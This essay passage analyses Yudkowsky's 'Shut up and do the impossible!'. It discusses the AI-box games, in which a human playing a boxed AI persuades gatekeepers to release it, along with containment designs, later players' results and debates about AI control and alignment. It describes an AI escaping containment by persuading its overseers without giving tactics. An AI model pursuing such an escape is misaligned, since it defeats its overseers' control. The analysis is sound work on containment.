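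A trusted third party could also check the games by reading the transcripts privately. Yudkowsky had listed a variant of the game in which a judge would listen to the chat, though only to decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted a harmful gift. An independent reader could have confirmed that the first two games took place and followed the rules, which would have answered Garret and part of Silas's complaint.

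### What one win can show

Yudkowsky sometimes called the games an experiment, but he wrote in the rules that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he left it to readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

An anecdote may be enough for Yudkowsky's main purpose. His opponents reasoned that no argument would persuade them because they could not imagine one that would. Before the second game, McFadzean said he could not imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get out. He then released Yudkowsky, a human playing the AI. If McFadzean meant what he said and the result is genuine, this one case shows that someone who cannot imagine being persuaded can still be persuaded.

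A superhuman AI would presumably be at least as persuasive as Yudkowsky, so a win for him suggests that it could win too, while a loss is little evidence of what it could do. Wallace, who had held out, believed that nothing with only ordinary sources of information about him could talk him into arbitrary actions over a chat channel. He didn't know what would happen if an AI could run a vast number of tests on a copy of his mind.

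A win also doesn't show that every kind of box would fail. In the game, one person has sole authority to release the AI, must keep listening, and may not consult friends. The builders of a real box could require several people to agree, or bar anyone who can release the AI from talking to it. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. His games tested the kind of box that people had proposed to him, in which one person talks to the AI and refuses to release it.

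### What five games cannot show

Five games are too few to show much about how often Yudkowsky would win. If he had the same chance in every game, three wins in five would give a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% to 95%. With a true chance of 15%, he would win at least three of five games about 1 time in 40, and with a true chance of 95%, he would win three or fewer about as rarely. Even this wide range is oversimplified, because the gatekeepers differed and Yudkowsky stopped after two losses in a row.

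The results are weak evidence that higher stakes made Yudkowsky more likely to lose. He won both games for small sums and only one of the three for large ones. One commenter suggested that he would lose more often if the gatekeeper had thousands of dollars to lose, and another replied that the essay had already reported that test. But three wins and two losses can fall in ten orders, three of which begin with two wins, so chance alone would produce this pattern 3 times in 10.

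Even a clearer pattern would not have shown that the money was responsible, because the later gatekeepers also differed from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought that most of the later ones were curious and not convinced that a box would work. They had also volunteered to risk a large sum, which may mean they were unusually sure of themselves.

Two of the later gatekeepers said they cared little about the money, but only one of them released Yudkowsky, so their accounts don't settle the matter either. The one who released him later wrote that they had meant to be indifferent to the stakes and had played out of interest in his methods. This gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside reason to win. Wallace, who kept him in, said that the money had mattered less to him than finding out what would happen, and that he had been too absorbed in the game to think about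 it.

Readers can learn even less from the games about effort, the subject of the essay. Yudkowsky said that he won "the hard way" and that a desperate effort failed him when he was losing. Testing whether one kind of effort works better than another would require many games in which the player tried in different ways against similar gatekeepers. With only five games, readers can't tell whether Yudkowsky won because of how he tried, because he had a talent for persuasion, or because his gatekeepers were willing to be persuaded. A transcript would help readers choose between these explanations, but it could not show what would have happened if he had tried less hard.

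### Games by other people

Garret tested his doubts in 2008 by playing the AI himself. He assumed that secrecy was necessary to win, which led him to an approach that he thought might work but would fail if people knew about it in advance. He lost. His attempt shows that a sceptic could come to see a practical use for secrecy, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's wins were real.

The best-known later player is a Less Wrong member who wrote as Tuxedage. He lost as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins later that year, one as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against SoundLogic. In late September he reported two more losses. By the end of the year he had won two more games and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That record matches the games he reported only if it leaves out his win as gatekeeper.

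Tuxedage changed the rules for his own games to require gatekeepers to pay attention. He complained that under Yudkowsky's rules a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without considering it, or check Facebook during the game. Yudkowsky had already ruled out turning away from the screen to listen to music, but he had not required the gatekeeper to think about what the AI said. Tuxedage's change makes a win for the AI more likely, so his results can't simply be added to Yudkowsky's.

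He kept his transcripts secret too, and said that it would probably cost less to hire him for another game than to buy the logs. One reader suspected that he was embarrassed by how weak the winning argument looked afterwards. Someone who had read the logs of the game with SoundLogic confirmed publicly that the players had followed the rules. That is only one person's word, but it is better than relying on the players alone. Nobody has reported a similar check of Yudkowsky's wins.

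When readers later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by the decision, he thought about it and said he didn't. He added that it had been more than a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while. This change of mind hardly matters for containment, since a real AI would need to persuade its gatekeeper only once, but it supports Yudkowsky's worry about consent. Tuxedage refused to play against friends because he thought a good enough AI player could damage the friendship.

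Nobody knows how many people have played. In 2013 Tuxedage believed that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, but he then added a link to one other win. Players may be more likely to write about a surprising win than a dull loss. Yudkowsky had recommended that players publicly announce each game and its stakes beforehand, which would make losses harder to leave unreported. Without a list of such announcements, the later games show only that a few other people have reported winning and that the gatekeeper usually holds out.

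## How readers and Yudkowsky have treated the advice since 2008

In 2008 readers wrote more about how Yudkowsky had won his AI-box games than about his advice on effort. But people kept returning to the advice, and more than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, on subjects including procrastination, Covid and consciousness.

When Less Wrong readers reread the Sequences in 2012, *[SEQ RERUN] Shut up and do the impossible!* introduced the essay with a short summary from the site's wiki. According to the summary, at the ultimate level of attacking a problem, "you simply shut up and solve the impossible problem." It left out Yudkowsky's advice to save this for very special occasions and his warning that people can lose.

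### The first reactions

The essay won over one early reader who had believed "with a certain smugness" that Yudkowsky's mission was impossible. The reader liked the idea of keeping one's judgement intact, refusing every form of relief and going ahead anyway, and thanked Yudkowsky for a message he could no longer send to his younger self.

Another reader recommended skipping the impossible if there was any other reasonable option. Yudkowsky had said much the same two days earlier, when he told most people to stick to the possible. He differed from this reader only in thinking that humanity had no other reasonable option with Friendly AI.

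A third reader doubted that great discoverers set out to do the impossible. This reader argued that Einstein worked on a problem he loved and found important while a patent office job paid his bills, and probably didn't calculate his chances of success. The reader concluded that people should ask whether they love the work. Love may sustain people for years better than constant tension does, but this advice offers little to someone who takes on a problem because lives depend on it, as Yudkowsky said he had.

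A commenter cited the Wright brothers as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's distrust of clever shortcuts, saying they had found one that made "impossible" flying machines possible. But the brothers first spent several years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests, so the example fits his advice better than the commenter supposed.

Tom McCabe said that the "awful tension" made his brain seize up and panic, and asked how to calm down enough to think. Yudkowsky answered with Douglas Adams's advice, "Don't panic," and added that anyone who couldn't do even that wouldn't have much luck with the extraordinary parts. This didn't help McCabe, who already knew that he shouldn't panic. The essay doesn't explain how to calm down either, and this is a real gap because a person who cannot think under the tension will do worse than one who has settled for trying.

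A similar complaint came up years later under Yudkowsky's *On Doing the Impossible*. The commenter buybuydandavis thought people often see the solution to their own problem and evade it. MixedNuts disagreed. In their experience, obvious solutions failed for reasons that stayed hidden, and after trying harder several times, it made more sense to look for a way around the weakness. Neither was discussing open research problems, but MixedNuts's point applies there too, since a person who keeps failing can't easily tell whether they lack resolve or face an obstacle they haven't seen.

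### "Impossible" or "very hard"

One reader saw no use for a category of things that are impossible but not mathematically impossible, and suspected that Yudkowsky had avoided "Shut up and do the very hard" because it sounded worse. Someone replied that the category is for things that seem impossible and might be, though nobody can prove it.

The reply is right about the difference, because a person who wants to climb a very hard mountain at least knows roughly what the climb involves. Another reader wanted quotation marks around the word "impossible" to make the meaning clear. But the quotation marks would imply that the problem can be solved, which people don't know in advance.

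Some problems belong in neither category. A Hawaii state agency employee, commenting on the Less Wrong post *What are your impossible problems?*, described an office that still uses typewriters, keeps paper records and requires ink signatures after 20 years of attempts to go digital. The commenter thought this ought to count as very hard, but called it impossible because of the record of failed attempts and the perverse incentives involved. People there know how to replace a typewriter but have no way to get others to agree to it, and a cleverer technical idea won't solve that.

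Remmelt Ellen raised the opposite worry in a June 2023 post asking whether the problem of controlling AI is unsolved or unsolvable. He began with Yudkowsky's remark that a problem may seem less impossible after a year or five of study, and asked whether two decades of study had made this problem seem any less so. He thought researchers had committed to solving it without establishing that a solution exists. He compared them to people who spent their lives on perpetual motion machines, and wanted more work on whether lasting control of self-sufficient AI is strictly impossible.

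Ellen didn't produce a proof that the field has accepted, so his comparison with perpetual motion may be right but remains unproven. But he identified work that the essay neglects, which is trying to prove that the problem is impossible. Researchers who look only for solutions are unlikely to finish such a proof.

### Small steps and many people

Phil Goetz had objected in a comment on *On Doing the Impossible* that science began when philosophers turned to easier problems. Another commenter, eric_falkenstein, described how this can go wrong. He cited the economist Steven Levitt, who said he would rather solve little problems than fail to solve big ones. He wrote that economists could now explain why sumo wrestlers cheat but still didn't understand business cycles, growth or inequality. A reader called frelkins answered with the example of Christiaan Huygens, who noticed while ill that the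 pendulums of his clocks always ended up swinging in opposite directions. The same kind of coupling occurs in lasers and fireflies.

Huygens's clocks show that a small problem can turn out to matter, but he couldn't have known beforehand that his would. A researcher following Goetz's advice still has to guess which small problems are relevant to the large one.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become head of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011) that people who can't solve a whole problem can still make progress on part of it. He opened with the example of an experiment by the mathematician Tim Gowers, who in January 2009 picked a hard problem he would "love to solve" and invited anyone to work on it with him in the comments of his blog. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded.

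This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's demand. Someone who sets out to post one useful comment can succeed without the problem being solved, and Yudkowsky had warned against goals of that kind. Yet the group got its proof. The two views are compatible if at least one person, in this case Gowers, keeps asking whether the pieces add up to a solution. The group also had an advantage over people working on Friendly AI. It knew the theorem was true, because two other mathematicians had proved it by a different method in 1991, and it only wanted a more elementary proof.

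Knowing that a problem can be solved may help people a great deal in solving it. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *On Really Trying*, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky sets a puzzle that had defeated some of the greatest statisticians in history. Yudkowsky tells readers he has already given them "a tremendous amount of help" by asking exactly the right question and saying that an answer is possible. A later reader of *On Doing the Impossible* wondered whether people would solve more open problems if someone told them that a solution existed. The reader half remembered a story about a student who solved a famous problem because he mistook it for homework. This happened in 1939 to George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley, copied two unsolved problems from the blackboard and handed in solutions.

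Dantzig believed that the problems could be solved, a belief that Yudkowsky's solver must do without. Dantzig was right, but a person who adopts that belief about an arbitrary open problem may be wrong. One of the last comments on the essay asks Yudkowsky to name the most impossible thing he has accomplished. A good answer would have given readers some evidence of the kind Dantzig thought he had.

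In 2014, Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, gave a different defence of attempting things that will probably fail. He reasoned that if everybody backs away because they will probably fail, the one person in a million who could succeed will never try, so a million people had better be trying. If each of them has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But if they all share a mistaken assumption, they may all fail, and adding more people changes little. Soares's argument therefore favours people who try different things, as Yudkowsky's idea of extraordinary effort does.

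### What the effort costs

One reader of *Shut up and do the impossible!* found that the advice worked too well. The reader's boss asked for something impossible, and the reader delivered it in two days, with some downsides. The boss came to expect such results and stopped asking whether a task was feasible or how long it would take. The reader did the impossible more than once, but came to dislike a job they had enjoyed for years and quit at the worst possible time. The reader still told others to do the impossible, but only when absolutely necessary and with some control over what people would expect afterwards.

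Yudkowsky had warned about the pain of losing. This reader won and was worn out anyway.

In 2020 Less Wrong readers argued over whether people should judge their effort by how much it hurts. One writer said they shouldn't, because the habit leads people to choose painful methods over effective ones, though he didn't claim that useful work never hurts. *pain is the unit of effort* took the other side, and the first writer commented that the difference between the two posts felt close to that between a desperate effort and an extraordinary one. Pain may be a reasonable measure of a desperate effort, which consists of pushing harder along a known path, but it's a poor measure of a search for new paths.

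Another comment on *pain is the unit of effort* suggests a better answer to McCabe's question about panic. The commenter had noticed that lower anxiety reduced hesitation and so improved performance, which lowered anxiety further. If this is common, it might help to practise on problems that only look impossible, where failure does little harm.

Raymond Arnold, who helps run Less Wrong and writes there as Raemon, has tried to teach the skill through exercises. In one, people had to plan a complete solution to a puzzle game level before making any moves. Many were confident in plans that then failed, a small, informal demonstration of what Yudkowsky called seizing on a false solution. A commenter argued instead that anyone who truly faces a problem with one attempt and no room for error should give up, rest, and check whether the constraint is real. Another replied that Yudkowsky would gladly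 take an easier route but saw no guarantee that one existed.

In *What are the skills for communicating "impossible problems can be defeated"*, a discussion from about 2025, Arnold modestly placed himself on perhaps the second tier of believing he could solve impossible-seeming problems, just above class exercises he saw no way to do. Another participant thought that talk of doing "the impossible" puts people off because it sounds like a bid for status, and that examples of such problems being solved would be more persuasive. Arnold's exercises do provide examples, but each is a puzzle designed to have an answer.

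### Experiments on hard goals

Yudkowsky's claim that people should aim to win rather than to try resembles one that psychologists have tested for decades. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people usually perform better with a specific, hard goal than when told to do their best. In a 1975 study, Latham and a colleague worked with logging-truck drivers who were loading their trucks to only about 60% of the legal weight. The researchers set a target of 94%, and loads rose to around 90% over the following months. The study had no comparison group, but many controlled experiments have found similar results.

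Harder and more specific goals help less as the work gets more complicated. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke pooled 125 studies in 1987 and found that such goals raised performance by about 0.76 standard deviations on simple tasks, such as reacting quickly or listing ideas. On the most complex tasks, which included business simulations and scientific and engineering work, the gain was about 0.42. That is still worthwhile, and it supports the complaint in *Trying to Try* about people who only want to have made an effort.

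Hard goals can hurt performance when people don't yet know how to do the task. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman reported in 1989 that a difficult performance target interfered with learning when US Air Force trainees were given it early in their training on a simulated air-traffic-control job. The trainees seemed to need their full attention for the task. Later experiments by Latham and others found that on unfamiliar, complex tasks people do better with a learning goal, such as finding a certain number of workable strategies, than with a target score. Yudkowsky's wording falls somewhere between the two. "Get out of the box" is a target, but "figure out how to get out of the Box" is closer to a learning goal, which these results favour.

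In 2011, the management researcher Sim Sitkin and colleagues defined a stretch goal as one that seems impossible given an organisation's current practices, skills and knowledge, which is close to Yudkowsky's weak sense of "impossible". They argued that such goals mainly help organisations that have recently done well and have resources to spare, but that struggling organisations are more likely to adopt them. Yudkowsky's account of his two lost games fits that pattern, since he made his desperate effort only after he had begun to lose.

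Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues tested stretch goals in 2017 by having people run a simulated company with either a moderate or a stretch target. A few people with stretch targets did very well. Many others replaced the target with a lower one of their own, or switched to trying to avoid bankruptcy. Average performance was no better than with moderate targets, and the results varied more.

For most managers that is a reason to avoid stretch goals. It matters less to someone who cares only about the best result in a large group, because greater variation produces more extreme successes. Even if nearly all of Soares's million people failed, they could still have been right to try, as long as the failures did no lasting harm. Failures with AI might do lasting harm, as Yudkowsky's example of the exploding truck suggests.

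None of these tasks is much like an open research problem. The drivers knew how to load a truck, the simulated companies responded to each decision within minutes, and somebody knew that a good score was achievable. A researcher working on Friendly AI might get no clear signal for years, and nobody can tell them whether a solution exists. The experiments give some support for aiming at a result, but they can't show whether holding an "awful tension" in mind for a decade does any good.

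### Yudkowsky after 2008

For years Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI worked on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. On April Fool's Day 2022 he announced that they had not solved it. He thought nobody else would solve it in time either, and dismissed the most prominent alternatives by name. Since survival was unattainable, he wrote, people should help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". At the end he called the announcement a joke, and then a preview of what he might need to say later, and few readers took it as only a joke.

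Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so any project that doubled the odds earned the same credit, however low they were. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would count for about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%. Someone who can't say whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million can still judge whether a project would double it. This partly solves the problem he had in 2008, when he found his estimates too unstable to state.

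Yudkowsky rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant giving up, since giving up would hardly improve the odds. He also told readers not to assume a lucky break just because every plan seemed hopeless without one. After a few such assumptions, he warned, they would be planning for a world that didn't exist. He had given similar advice in 2008, when he told readers to keep the gatekeeper's "no" in mind.

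But many readers protested. One argued that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the formal goal. This reader wanted to survive into a wonderful future and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for a dignified death. Another answered Yudkowsky with Dylan Thomas's poem about raging against the dying of the light. Others were distressed and asked how to live with the news.

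The 2008 essay supports the objection about motivation, since Yudkowsky warned there against both expecting to fail and taking comfort in having tried. Dignity points allow that comfort because a person can earn them and still lose. He could answer that they reward only real improvements in the odds, not sincere but useless work. That makes them a stricter goal than "do your best", but a person can still meet it without winning.

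In a long list of reasons for pessimism two months later, Yudkowsky explained that he wasn't claiming anything was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. But he thought they lacked time and the chance to learn from failed attempts, because the first serious failure might kill everyone.

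Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned Yudkowsky's confidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), arguing that his record on dramatic forecasts was mixed. Around 2001, for example, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build a transhuman AI by 2020 at the latest, and probably by about 2010. Garfinkel later said that he should have dropped his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, or defended it more explicitly. The old forecast is still relevant because Yudkowsky may have learned from badly underestimating the problem, or may now be overestimating it.

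After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, some readers argued that it understood human values well enough that MIRI should consider alignment easier than it had expected. MIRI's side replied that it had doubted whether anyone could make a capable AI care about what people want, not whether the AI would understand it. Another reader, echoing Goetz without mentioning him, described much of MIRI's theory as philosophy that had failed to become science.

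In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky instead called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. He would have allowed an exception for AI that worked only on biology. In an interview soon afterwards, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he put more hope in making humans smarter. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

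If Yudkowsky's goal all along was for humanity to survive, then dropping a method he no longer expected to work in time is consistent with wanting to win, and continuing the research just to have tried would have been stranger. Although the change can look like a plain retreat from the essay, in which he criticised AI researchers for calling Friendly AI impossible, he had by then worked on the problem for about two decades, and the essay had allowed that people can lose.

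A global halt also seems impossible to many people, as the agency's typewriters do. Understanding what it would mean to stop takes no new theory, but governments and companies with strong reasons to continue would have to agree. Yudkowsky once complained about people who shrugged and said that corporations or the military would build AI first. He has since taken on the obstacle they pointed to, though most of what he wrote about impossible problems concerned ones that a person can solve by understanding them better.
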